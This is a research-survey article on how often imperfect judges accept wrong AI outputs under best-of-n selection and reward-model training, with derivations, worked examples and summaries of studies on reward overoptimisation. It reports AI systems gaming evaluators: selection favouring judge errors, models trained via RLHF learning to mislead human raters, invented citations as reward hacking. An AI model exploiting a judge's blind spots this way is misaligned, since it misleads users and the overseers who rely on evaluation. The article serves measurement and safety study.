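# Measuring persuasive falsehood in selected AI outputs when ground truth is scarce

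## What persuasive falsehood is and how it is counted

Many AI systems produce several candidate outputs for one request and return the one an evaluator rates highest. The evaluator may be a person or another model, and it makes mistakes. A persuasive falsehood is an incorrect output that the evaluator accepts. Researchers want to know how common these outputs are, and whether choosing among candidates makes them more common than returning the first attempt would.

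In programming, both questions can be answered. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a small language model write sixteen programs for each of 120 problems. The same model then served as the evaluator. It saw the problem and a program, but no reference solution or test results, and accepted or rejected the program. The procedure kept one program that the evaluator had accepted. Zhou also ran every program against hidden unit tests, which are short automatic checks that compare a program's output with the expected one. If the kept program fails those tests, a real system would have given the user a program that the evaluator accepted but that does not work.

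Such programs can be wrong in small ways. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) describes a task of returning only the positive numbers in a list. One model's solution also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed the benchmark's original tests, which contained only whole numbers, but failed a fuller set that included decimals. Another program worked except on empty lists. A quick reader could easily miss either fault.

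### Terms

A *judge* is a person, a prompted language model or a *reward model* that scores or accepts outputs. Developers train a reward model on preference data (records of which of two outputs people liked better) so that it can score any output. *Ground truth* is whether an output is actually correct, regardless of any judge's opinion. On some tasks, an *answer key*, such as a reference answer, a test suite or a proof checker, can stand in for ground truth. An *open-ended task*, such as writing a report, a plan or a research argument, has no answer key.

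The programming case uses *best-of-n selection*. As *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes it, the same model independently generates n outputs for the same prompt, the judge scores each one, and the procedure returns the output with the highest score. The model itself does not change. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) counts this among the most widely used ways to improve a model's answers after training. When n is 1 there is no selection, and a larger n means more *selection pressure*, the general term for how strongly a procedure optimises outputs against a judge. Researchers also measure selection pressure by how far the distribution of returned outputs has moved from the original model's distribution, which lets them compare selection with training.

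Some judges return a score instead of a verdict. To count persuasive falsehoods with such a judge, someone has to decide what score amounts to acceptance, and that choice affects every count that follows. Zhou set the threshold at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Errors, accepted errors and the effect of selection

Three quantities are easy to confuse. A model's ordinary errors are all its incorrect outputs, whether or not the judge accepts them. Its persuasive falsehoods are the incorrect outputs that the judge accepts, and a model can produce many of these without any selection. The effect of selection is the rate of persuasive falsehoods among the selected outputs minus the rate among single, unselected outputs from the same model.

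An invented example shows how much these can differ. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving any given problem, and the judge accepts 90% of correct programs and 40% of wrong ones. If the model writes one program for each of 100 problems, about 30 are correct and 70 are wrong, and the judge accepts 28 of the wrong ones. Now suppose the model writes sixteen programs per problem and returns one picked at random from those the judge accepted. The judge will almost certainly accept at least one of the sixteen. About 27 of every 55 accepted programs are correct, so about 49 of the 100 returned programs are correct and 51 are wrong, and the judge has accepted all 51.

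Selection raised accuracy from 30% to 49%, but it also raised persuasive falsehoods from 28 to 51 per hundred. It removed the errors that the judge could recognise. Selection therefore looks like a success if only accuracy is reported, and like a failure if only accepted errors are. The example assumes that all problems are equally hard and that the judge's verdicts on the candidates are independent. Real problems and judges will not satisfy these assumptions, but the outcomes are counted the same way in any experiment.

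In this example, the judge still accepts 40% of the wrong programs in the full pool, but it has accepted every wrong program that the procedure returns. A judge's error rate therefore means little unless we know which outputs it covers. *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026) reaches the related conclusion, from experiments with groups of models, that a judge's reliability varies with the candidates it evaluates.

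That work also separates three possible causes of a wrong final answer. The generator may have produced no correct candidate, the judge may have failed to recognise a correct one among plausible errors, or the rule that picks the final answer may not have used the judge's findings. If all sixteen programs are wrong, no judge could have picked a good one, although a better judge could have rejected them all. A count of persuasive falsehoods includes the wrong answer whatever its cause, so one has to look at the whole pool of candidates before blaming the judge's preferences.

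To separate existing error from error that selection amplified, Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, suggests subtracting the gap between judge and truth in the original model from the gap after optimisation. Without that baseline, researchers who find many accepted errors among selected outputs cannot attribute them to selection. Selection can also improve answers on average. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), which tested language-model judges on open-ended questions, the average gain of the selected answer over a single answer grew from 7.8 points with four candidates to 17.2 with forty. A separate model graded the answers, so the measured gain also depends on a model's judgment.

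### Why no intent is needed

"Persuasive" here describes an output's effect on a judge and does not imply any intent to persuade. Khalaf and colleagues explain why selection favours overrated outputs by comparing it to the *winner's curse* in auctions. Bidders estimate an item's worth with some error, and the highest bid tends to come from someone who guessed too high. A judge's score likewise reflects both the output's quality and the judge's error. Picking the highest of many scores therefore favours overrated outputs as well as good ones, and more candidates mean more chances to draw a badly overrated one.

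Selecting outputs by score can favour a judge's mistakes, and this requires neither language nor a plan. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) finds the pattern in models that control robots, where a larger n increasingly favours candidate actions whose predicted scores are too high. Wahi argues more generally that the optimiser need not represent the judge's weakness, because keeping high-scoring outputs is enough to concentrate the judge's mistakes. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) holds that selection will find wrong outputs if wrong outputs can satisfy the judge.

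Training against a judge can have a similar effect by changing the generator itself. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, call the outcome "U-Sophistry", where the U stands for "unintended by the developers". They contrast it with experiments in which researchers deliberately prompt or train a model to deceive.

Evidence from the judge's side also suggests that intent matters less than one might expect. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen models that can read images by having them accept or reject answers to questions about pictures. The researchers kept each answer fixed and varied the explanation. On average, a plain justification made the judges accept wrong answers about as often as arguments the researchers had built with 41 persuasion techniques. Measuring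 only manipulative rhetoric would therefore miss much of the problem.

### Two rates and a gap

When a judge accepts or rejects each output in a given set, its *true-positive rate* (TPR) is the share of correct outputs it accepts, and its *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of incorrect outputs it accepts. Its false-negative rate (FNR), the share of correct outputs it rejects, is 1 − TPR.

The *judge–truth gap* is the judge's acceptance rate minus the true accuracy of the same outputs. If a judge accepts 90% of a system's answers and 60% are correct, the gap is 30 percentage points. It is a natural headline figure because it measures how much the judge overestimates the system's accuracy.

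Write *a* for the accuracy. Accepted outputs are either correct or incorrect, so the acceptance rate is the sum of two parts:

acceptance = *a* × TPR + (1 − *a*) × FPR

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) both work from this identity, which shows that the raw acceptance rate is in general a biased estimate of accuracy. Subtract *a* from both sides. Since *a* × TPR − *a* equals −*a* × (1 − TPR), which is −*a* × FNR, the result is the decomposition that Zhou uses:

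gap = (1 − *a*) × FPR − *a* × FNR

(1 − *a*) × FPR is the share of all outputs that are wrong but accepted, which are the persuasive falsehoods. *a* × FNR is the share that are correct but rejected. The gap is the first share minus the second, so it understates persuasive falsehood by the share of correct outputs that the judge rejected.

Lee and colleagues illustrate the bias with a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. Applied to 1,000 outputs at three levels of accuracy, the arithmetic gives:

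| True accuracy | Wrong and accepted | Correct and rejected | Judge–truth gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 210 | 30 | +18 points |
| 75% | 75 | 75 | 0 |
| 90% | 30 | 90 | −6 points |

At 75% accuracy, the judge's acceptance rate matches the accuracy exactly, yet 75 of the 1,000 outputs are persuasive falsehoods. At 90%, the judge appears too harsh overall but still accepts 30 false outputs. A gap near zero between acceptance rate and accuracy can mean that the judge is good, or that its false acceptances and false rejections cancel out.

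The false-positive rate is not enough on its own either, because a judge can bring it to zero by rejecting everything. In Zhou, Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model, came close to doing this as a judge of programs. Under a strict instruction, it accepted none of the wrong programs and only 10% of the correct ones. Under a more balanced instruction, it accepted 92% of the wrong programs and 97% of the correct ones. Under both instructions, it barely separated correct programs from wrong ones, with TPR − FPR at most 0.10. Reporting only one rate under one instruction could have made the judge look very safe or very generous.

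Reporting how often the judge is right overall does not help either. In the picture experiment of Cai and colleagues, plausible explanations raised the average share of wrong answers accepted from about 58% to 70% or slightly more, and the share of correct answers accepted from about 77% to 87 or 88%. These changes nearly offset each other in the judges' overall accuracy, which fell by less than two points. The published averages imply that the judge–truth gap grew from roughly 20 points to 32, because both changes raised overall acceptance. But the gap hides the problem in the 75% row of the table. Reporting both acceptance rates along with overall accuracy reveals the problem in both cases.

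Papers also divide the number of persuasive falsehoods by different totals. In the 75% row, persuasive falsehoods make up 30% of the wrong outputs, 7.5% of all outputs and 10% of the accepted ones. Stroebl and colleagues mostly use accuracy among accepted outputs, the figure that matters to a user who sees only those outputs. To compare false-positive rates before and after training, Wen and colleagues use only the questions that both versions of the model got wrong. Otherwise, a change in which questions the model gets wrong could be mistaken for a change in how convincing its errors are.

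Reward models complicate measurement further because their scores have arbitrary units. Wahi points out that a score equal to true quality plus a constant differs from true quality by that constant everywhere but still ranks every output correctly, so selecting with it does no harm. A judge can also agree fairly well with the truth across a whole dataset yet choose badly among candidates for one prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested a judge on 5,000 prompts with four candidate answers each. Its scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 overall but only 0.27 within a prompt, and its picks achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved. Much of the overall agreement came from differences between prompts, which don't help a judge choose among answers to the same prompt.

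### Measuring without an answer key

All these quantities require someone to know which outputs are correct. A proof checker comes closest to establishing this, since it does not pass invalid proofs. Unit tests are weaker. Stroebl and colleagues counted programs as correct if they passed a much larger test suite, and noted that any errors this suite also missed would mean the problem was bigger than they had measured. They add that the false positives would have been invisible if they had used the same limited tests to both select and grade the programs. Similarly, if any judge's verdict is also the measure of correctness, the judge–truth gap is zero by construction.

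Where an answer key exists, a system can often use it and needs no judge. People turn to judges for open-ended outputs such as reports, plans and arguments because nothing else is available to score them, and there the false-positive rate has no ready denominator. Zhou's audit, for example, depends on answers that a program can check, and he leaves open-ended outputs to future work. Wen and colleagues observe that untimed experts can usually establish correctness but cost too much for large-scale use. Even a single detail can take work to check. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that an invented reference looks exactly as well supported as a real one to an evaluator who does not look it up, and most training and evaluation pipelines do not look references up.

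Researchers measure persuasive falsehood in several ways. Some treat the scores of a *gold reward model*, usually the larger of two, as the truth and optimise outputs against a weaker *proxy reward model*. Others use tasks that have an answer key, such as code and mathematics, and let only the researchers see the key. Wen and colleagues, among others, give human judges limited time to rule on outputs whose correctness the researchers already know. In *expert adjudication*, specialists with enough time and access rule on outputs that have no key. A *held-out judge*, one that took no part in selection or training, can rescore the selected outputs. Researchers can also write questions for which they know the truth in advance. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) asks about items that do not exist, and *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* uses unanswerable questions, for which any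 citation must be invented. Lee and colleagues, among others, use statistical methods that estimate the judge's two error rates from a small set of human labels, then use those rates to correct the acceptance rate on a much larger set.

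## What selection does to a judge's errors in theory

Elementary probability predicts when selection helps, when it stops helping and when it does harm, which covers much of the findings from these methods. In the simplest case, the judge only accepts or rejects, and all problems are equally hard.

### A judge that accepts or rejects

In an experiment by Zhou, a small model judged its own answers to school mathematics problems. It answered 20.9% of the problems correctly, and accepted 96.4% of its correct answers and 65.1% of its wrong ones. At these rates, a single answer is correct and accepted with probability 0.209 × 0.964 = 0.201, and wrong and accepted with probability 0.791 × 0.651 = 0.515. The judge therefore accepts 71.6% of single answers, and only 28% of those it accepts are correct.

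If the generator instead writes n independent answers to each problem and we return one of the accepted answers at random, the chance that the judge rejects every answer is 8% with two answers and 0.6% with four. Nearly every problem therefore ends in an accepted answer when n is large. But each accepted answer still has a 72% chance of being wrong, because drawing more answers changes neither the generator nor the judge. As n grows, accuracy rises from 20.9% to a limit of 28%, while persuasive falsehoods rise from 51 to 72 per hundred problems.

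The ceiling is easier to see in odds (correct answers per wrong one):

odds after acceptance = odds before × TPR / FPR

Here the odds that an answer is correct go from 0.264 to 0.264 × 1.48 = 0.391, a probability of 28%. The judge's verdict multiplies the odds once, however many candidates there are. To reach 90% accuracy with this generator, the judge would have to accept fewer than 3% of wrong answers while accepting 96.4% of correct ones. A panel of judges could get closer to 90% if its members made different mistakes, but judges tend to accept the same wrong answers.

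Stroebl and colleagues described this ceiling in 2024 for systems that resample until a program passes its tests. If a strong model's first attempt is correct more often than a weak model's passing attempts are, no amount of resampling lets the weak model catch up. They checked this on two benchmarks of short programming tasks, sampling at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. Weaker models' passing programs failed a much larger test suite more often, and some models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited sampling.

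Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models understand the tasks less well and so write fragile code. The odds formula offers a simpler explanation for at least part of the trend. With the same tests and the same false-positive rate, a less accurate generator will have a larger share of wrong programs among those that pass. The larger gap is therefore not evidence, on its own, that a weak model's errors are harder to catch. Poor tests drive much of the effect. The trend was steeper on tasks where fewer than 90% of passing programs were correct. These made up 70 of 150 tasks on HumanEval and 128 of 321 on MBPP.

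### Problems the generator never solves

Now suppose the generator always fails on half of the problems and gets 41.8% of its answers right on the other half. Its single-answer accuracy is still 20.9%. If the judge's two rates stay the same, the judge still accepts 71.6% of single answers, and 28% of those are correct. Averages over single answers therefore can't distinguish this case from the first.

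The two cases differ when n is large. On problems the generator never solves, the judge eventually accepts a wrong answer. On the rest, about 52% of accepted answers are correct. Overall accuracy ends at 26%, below the 28% among single accepted answers, because the judge no longer screens out any of the problems the generator never solves. With one answer per problem, it rejected 35% of the answers to them. In the extreme case, where the generator always solves 20.9% of problems and never solves the others, selection leaves accuracy at 20.9%.

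Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, treat the general case. They let each problem have its own success rate θ and look at *coverage*, the share of problems with at least one correct answer among n:

coverage = 1 − average of (1 − θ)ⁿ

As the number of answers grows, coverage approaches the share of problems the generator can solve. When problems vary in difficulty, coverage is also lower than the average success rate suggests. In the example, ten answers would cover 90% of problems if all were equally hard, but they cover just under 50% when the generator can never solve half of them. Bay and Yearick assume a checker that always recognises a correct answer, and note that an imperfect one adds a second limit. Both limits apply in the example, since the generator can solve only half of the problems and the judge's errors lose nearly half of those.

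Researchers can also create hopeless problems on purpose. In a test of how a model trains on its own accepted answers, *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaced the reference answer with "0" on 20% of its mathematics problems, so that an automatic checker would normally reject the right answer and accept a wrong one. The procedure found an answer that matched the corrupted label 4.3% of the time when it sampled two answers per problem, and 28.1% of the time when it sampled sixteen.

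### Outputs that pass only after many attempts

If all problems are equally hard, it makes no difference whether an answer passed on the first attempt or the fiftieth. If they vary, each rejection is evidence that the problem is a hard one, where accepted answers are more often wrong. Suppose that type i makes up a share *wᵢ* of the problems, that the generator's accuracy on it is *aᵢ*, and that the judge accepts a share *Aᵢ* of the answers. Among answers that the judge first accepts at attempt k, the false share is

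Σ *wᵢ* (1 − *Aᵢ*)ᵏ⁻¹ (1 − *aᵢ*) FPR / Σ *wᵢ* (1 − *Aᵢ*)ᵏ⁻¹ *Aᵢ*

The factor (1 − *Aᵢ*)ᵏ⁻¹ is the probability that the first k − 1 attempts all failed. With only one type of problem, this factor cancels, so the result does not depend on k.

Stroebl and colleagues use a model of this kind with two types of task. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, they estimate from HumanEval that 58% of tasks are easy, with 87% of attempts correct, and 42% are hard, with 13% correct. The tests accept every correct program and 25% of wrong ones. Those values give:

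| Attempt | Hard tasks among those with no accepted program yet | Programs accepted at this attempt that are wrong | Correct programs per wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 16% | 5.1 |
| 2 | 83% | 42% | 1.4 |
| 3 | 97% | 58% | 0.72 |
| Very late | nearly 100% | 63% | 0.60 |

Rao and colleagues derive the same tendency for a single problem of unknown difficulty. They assume that the checker accepts every correct answer. If an answer first passes at attempt N, the natural estimate of the problem's pass rate is 1/N. Solving for the generator's accuracy and applying Bayes' theorem gives a false share of

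(N − 1) × FPR / (1 − FPR), up to a maximum of 100%

With a false-positive rate of 10%, the false share is 11% at the second attempt, 33% at the fourth, 78% at the eighth and 100% from the tenth onwards. These figures are too extreme, because one run of failures is weak evidence for a pass rate. Rao and colleagues therefore also treat the accuracy as uncertain, with every value equally likely at the outset, and prove that the expected false share still rises with every additional attempt.

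To measure this, the researchers had Qwen3-8B, another small open model, write up to eight answers per problem, and a program checked only whether the final answer matched the reference. They grouped problems by whether it took two, three to four, or five to eight attempts to get both a pass and a failure. Problems in the last two groups had no passes within the smaller attempt limits. Three people with doctorates in mathematics reviewed 100 passing answers from each group without knowing which group an answer came from. They judged 28% to be false positives in the two-attempt group, 35% at three to four attempts and 49% at five to eight.

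The rise from 28% to 49% is too large to be due to chance in samples of this size, but the rise from 28% to 35% could be. The false share also grows much more slowly than the simple formula implies, since under that formula 28% at two attempts would mean 84% at four. Because the checker compared final answers, many of these false positives are presumably correct answers with unsound reasoning, which an answer key would count as right. Each answer had only one reviewer, so nobody knows how often the reviewers would have disagreed. When two language models judged larger samples from the same groups, the share of false positives also rose but was much lower, going from 12% to 24% with one model and from 7% to 13% with the other.

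### When another attempt stops paying

Further sampling can still be worthwhile as the false share rises, because a late pass may be correct and the alternative is no answer. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Stroebl and colleagues gave a system 1 point for returning a correct program, nothing if no program passed, and a penalty of between 0 and 8 points for returning a wrong program that had passed. They computed the average reward for every limit on attempts up to 200.

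At a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models plotted, which came from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. This holds even if computing is free. When the penalty is high enough, the best limit is zero attempts.

The last column of the table shows why there is a limit. Another attempt is worth making only while the number of correct programs per wrong one is greater than the penalty. In that model, two attempts are best with a penalty of 1, one is best with a penalty of 2, and even the first is not worth making with a penalty above 5.1. If the penalty is below 0.6, every further attempt is worth making. The limit therefore depends partly on the penalty, and a benchmark that reports only the share of problems solved will not show it, because such a benchmark in effect uses a penalty of zero. The effect's size also differs between models for reasons nobody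 has identified. False positives increased steeply with attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama and Command families, for which much larger limits were best when the penalty was low.

Stroebl and colleagues also asked models to follow rules on naming, line length and comments. For every model and every rule, the false positives, which passed the original tests but not the larger suite, followed the rule less often than programs that passed both. This may not carry over to other judges, because unit tests don't check style and untidy code passes them as easily as tidy code. A judge that reads the program may well reject the untidy errors, and the errors that survive would then look better than these did.

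### Judges that give scores

For best-of-n selection with a judge that returns a score, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, prove a simple result. Measure both the judge's score and the answer's true quality in standard deviations from their averages, and let ρ be the correlation between them. If the two are jointly normal and the candidates are independent, then

expected true quality of the pick = ρ × expected highest score among n

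Under these assumptions, quality equals ρ times the score plus a remainder that is independent of the score and averages zero. Because the choice of candidate depends only on the scores, the remainder still averages zero for the chosen candidate. Its quality is therefore, on average, ρ times its score.

The expected highest score is about 1.77 standard deviations with 16 candidates, 2.51 with 100 and 3.24 with 1,000. If the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, the expected true quality of the selected answer rises by half as much, to 0.88, 1.25 and 1.62. So selection keeps improving the answers, but the judge's overrating of them grows just as fast. To match a perfect judge that has n candidates, this judge needs roughly n⁴ candidates in the limit of large n (n to the power 1/ρ² for a correlation of ρ). Reddy M and Karmakar found that when n is 16 or less, the formula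 overstates the number needed by a factor of up to 24.

In this model, more selection never lowers quality as long as the correlation is positive. Real judges can do worse or better than the model predicts. Reddy M and Karmakar built a toy task of writing four-step programs and trained a judge that looked only at which symbols a program contained. The true score of the programs it picked peaked at around 512 candidates and had fallen most of the way back by 2,048, while the judge's own scores kept rising. In a larger version of the task, quality levelled off instead of falling. By contrast, language-model judges whose scores had a correlation of only about 0.12 with true quality delivered 74% of a perfect judge's value at 32 candidates, because they ranked the best answers well.

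Selection uses only the order of the scores, so its results depend on the relationship between ranks. When Reddy M and Karmakar estimated the correlation from ranks and used the actual distribution of quality, their predictions for the language-model judges had a median error of about 4%.

The assumption of normal errors matters most at the extremes, because a normal distribution makes very large errors extremely rare. Under a *heavy-tailed* distribution, the probability of an error falls more slowly with its size than any exponential, so a large enough pool will contain enormous errors.

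A hypothetical judge scores 999 of every 1,000 candidates exactly right and gives the other one a bonus unrelated to its quality. The bonuses vary widely in size and are all far larger than any difference in quality, so if the pool contains any, the candidate with the largest bonus is picked. A pool of 100 candidates has a 10% chance of containing a bonus, and the pick is on average 2.3 standard deviations better than a random answer. With 1,000 candidates, the chance rises to 63% and the average gain drops to 1.2 standard deviations. With 5,000, the pool almost certainly contains a bonus, and the pick is hardly better than a random answer, although its score is higher than in the smaller pools. An accuracy check on a few hundred candidates might not include any of this judge's errors.

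*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) analyses the corresponding problem in training. To stop a model from exploiting the reward model, developers often penalise it for moving away from its original distribution of outputs, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This penalty can fail when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, because a model can produce hugely overrated outputs so rarely that the divergence stays small, while their scores still dominate the average. Training will not necessarily produce such a model, and true quality may rise along with the score. A bounded or light-tailed reward prevents the failure.

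We can't tell much about the quality of selected outputs from the divergence either. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* gives the standard limit for best-of-n selection, log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 at n = 16 and 4.5 at n = 256. This limit is the same whether the judge is perfect or useless. Bounding the judge's score also doesn't prevent persuasive falsehoods. In the first example, the judge gave only yes/no verdicts, and 72% of the picks were wrong.

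### How large the gap can get

A judge can accept at most 100% of a set of outputs, so the judge–truth gap cannot exceed 1 − accuracy. Zhou reaches the same limit from the decomposition in the previous section, because (1 − *a*) × FPR is at most 1 − *a*, and subtracting the correct answers the judge rejects can only lower it.

In the first example, single answers have a gap of 51 points and a limit of 79. With a large n, accuracy rises to 28%, which lowers the limit to 72 points. The gap reaches that limit because the judge accepts everything the procedure returns. Selection can therefore improve accuracy and still widen the gap to its limit.

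No data could violate the bound if the acceptance rate and the accuracy refer to the same outputs, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. A forecast that uses the accuracy from before optimisation can fail, but it worked in Zhou's training runs because training left accuracy almost unchanged. The gap reached 0.735 out of a possible 0.791 where the model answered without reasoning, and 0.086 out of 0.164 where it reasoned step by step and was usually right. A small gap in an accurate system is therefore weak evidence that the judge is good, because the system may have made few errors for the judge to accept.

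### Every n from one pool of samples

A researcher can see how persuasive falsehood changes with n without rerunning the whole procedure for each value. Given N scored answers to one problem, the procedure for any smaller n amounts to choosing n of them at random and keeping the one with the highest score, and the researcher can count the possible choices exactly.

Rank the answers from the lowest score (1) to the highest (N), and write C(x, y) for the number of ways to choose y things from x. The answer at rank i wins if the chosen set contains it and the other n − 1 all come from the i − 1 answers below it. Its probability of winning is therefore

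C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

The expected accuracy of best-of-n on that problem is the sum of these weights over the ranks where the answer is correct. The same weights give the expected rate of any other property, such as being both wrong and accepted. Averaging over problems gives the whole curve.

Suppose four answers have scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the judge accepts anything above 0.6. The answers scoring 0.5 and 0.7 are correct, and the other two are wrong.

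| | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that 0.2 (wrong) wins | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chance that 0.5 (correct) wins | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| Chance that 0.7 (correct) wins | 1/4 | 2/6 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Chance that 0.9 (wrong) wins | 1/4 | 3/6 | 3/4 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Acceptance rate | 50% | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Persuasive falsehoods | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
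| Judge–truth gap | 0 | 33 points | 75 points | 100 points |

Going from one candidate to two leaves accuracy unchanged and doubles the persuasive falsehoods.

A yes/no judge produces ties, so the procedure has to pick at random among the accepted answers. If the judge accepts A of the N answers, and F of those are false, the expected share of persuasive falsehoods is F/A × [1 − C(N − A, n) / C(N, n)]. The term in brackets is the chance that a random set of n answers contains at least one accepted answer. Stroebl and colleagues approximated a similar curve by shuffling each task's 200 programs 1,000 times. Counting combinations, as this formula does, gives the average over all possible shuffles directly.

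*Rent-Seeking Language Models* draws 256 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and obtains expectations for every n up to 256 that are exact only in the sense that resampling adds no noise. The pool is itself a sample, and when n is 256, the estimate for each prompt depends on a single answer. More answers to the same prompts are also a poor substitute for more prompts. Bay and Yearick calculate that if the correlation between attempts at the same problem is 0.1, a thousand attempts give about as much information on average accuracy as ten independent ones.

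## Experiments with a gold reward model as the standard

Measuring how quality changes under selection takes far more human ratings than most researchers can afford. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a large "gold" reward model instead of human raters. Later experiments with a gold model mostly follow their design, with different models, more data or other optimisation methods.

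### The design

The gold model was a reward model with 6 billion parameters from an earlier OpenAI project on following written instructions. A generator with 1.2 billion parameters wrote pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the gold model scored each response. The researchers labelled the higher-scoring response in each pair as the better one, and collected 100,000 such comparisons. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of them and kept the rest for testing.

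They then optimised outputs against each proxy, both by best-of-n selection, with up to 60,000 candidates per prompt, and by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the generator so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The gold model then scored the optimised outputs. All scores are measured in standard deviations of the gold scores, with the original generator's average set to 0.

The proxy is imperfect here because it is smaller than the gold model and was trained on a limited number of the gold model's labels. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the difference in size is meant to imitate the real situation, in which human preferences are too complex for any reward model to capture fully.

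On average, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. Gao and colleagues call this *overoptimisation*.

### The formula and its peak

The amount of optimisation is measured by the KL divergence between the optimised outputs and the original ones. If the original generator produces output y with probability π₀(y) and the optimised system produces it with probability π(y), then

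KL = average of log[π(y) / π₀(y)] over outputs y from the optimised system

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues use the formula given in the previous section, log n − (n − 1)/n. They write d for the square root of the KL divergence and find that the average gold score under best-of-n closely follows

R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here α is the initial rate of improvement, and β determines how quickly further optimisation eats into it. Setting the derivative α − 2βd to zero puts the peak at d = α/2β, where the gold score is α²/4β. The score returns to its starting level at d = α/β. (A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but that is the position of the peak, not its height.)

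The paper shows its fitted values only in charts, so this example uses invented ones, α = 1 and β = 0.25. The gold score then peaks at d = 2, a divergence of 4 nats, where it equals 1 standard deviation.

| Candidates (n) | KL in nats | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 4.5 | 2.13 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
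| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The curve is very flat around its peak. A researcher who stopped at 256 candidates would report that the gold score had levelled off, and even at 1,000 the decline could easily be mistaken for noise. Whether an experiment finds a decline therefore depends a good deal on how many candidates it uses.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results well when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to existing data. For reinforcement learning they found a different form, R(d) = d(α − β log d), which peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). It has infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right near the start of training.

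Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same change in gold score, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. Their gold scores look much more alike when plotted against the proxy's score.

In the previous section's model with normal errors, quality rises whenever the judge's score rises, only more slowly, so that model doesn't explain why the gold score eventually falls. Gao and colleagues think that this kind of error explains why the gold score initially rises less than the proxy's. They attribute the later decline mostly to outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on, where the proxy's scores stop tracking the gold model's. This fits their finding that β shrinks smoothly as proxies get larger. Using a generator with 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion barely changed the divergence at which the gold score peaked or the gap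 between proxy and gold scores.

### What later work changed

The original results were least clear about the effect of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, re-examined this effect with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion from a different model family. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 gold-labelled comparisons, drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest average gold score each proxy reached at any n. This peak grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) only from 2.5 to 3.6, so extra data improves robustness very slowly. The exact form of this growth is less certain than its slowness, because for the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted almost as well (R²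 of 0.990 against 0.992).

They also prove an upper bound in a simplified model where the quality of responses is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If K is the permitted KL divergence and p the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt, then

gain in true quality ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Once K passes the second term, more optimisation can't raise the bound, because the comparisons don't contain enough information about which responses are best. Aouad and colleagues found each peak by looking at gold scores, which nobody has outside such an experiment, so in practice it is hard to know when to stop.

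Other work replaced the proxy or the gold model. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the proxy reward came from a rubric, a list of grading criteria. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score rose to 72%. The final gap was 44 points, which would put the gold score at about 28%, so the gap grew mostly because the proxy score rose. On science questions, the gold score fell much more, by 22 points.

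A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reports similar declines in methods that train directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In one such study, *RePO* (2025), performance, measured by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers, again rose and then fell.

Researchers also now routinely use this design to test new reward models. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) used it to compare three proxies on 1,000 prompts with up to 405 candidates each. The conventional proxy scored its own picks higher than the other two scored theirs, but the gold model scored the conventional proxy's picks lowest.

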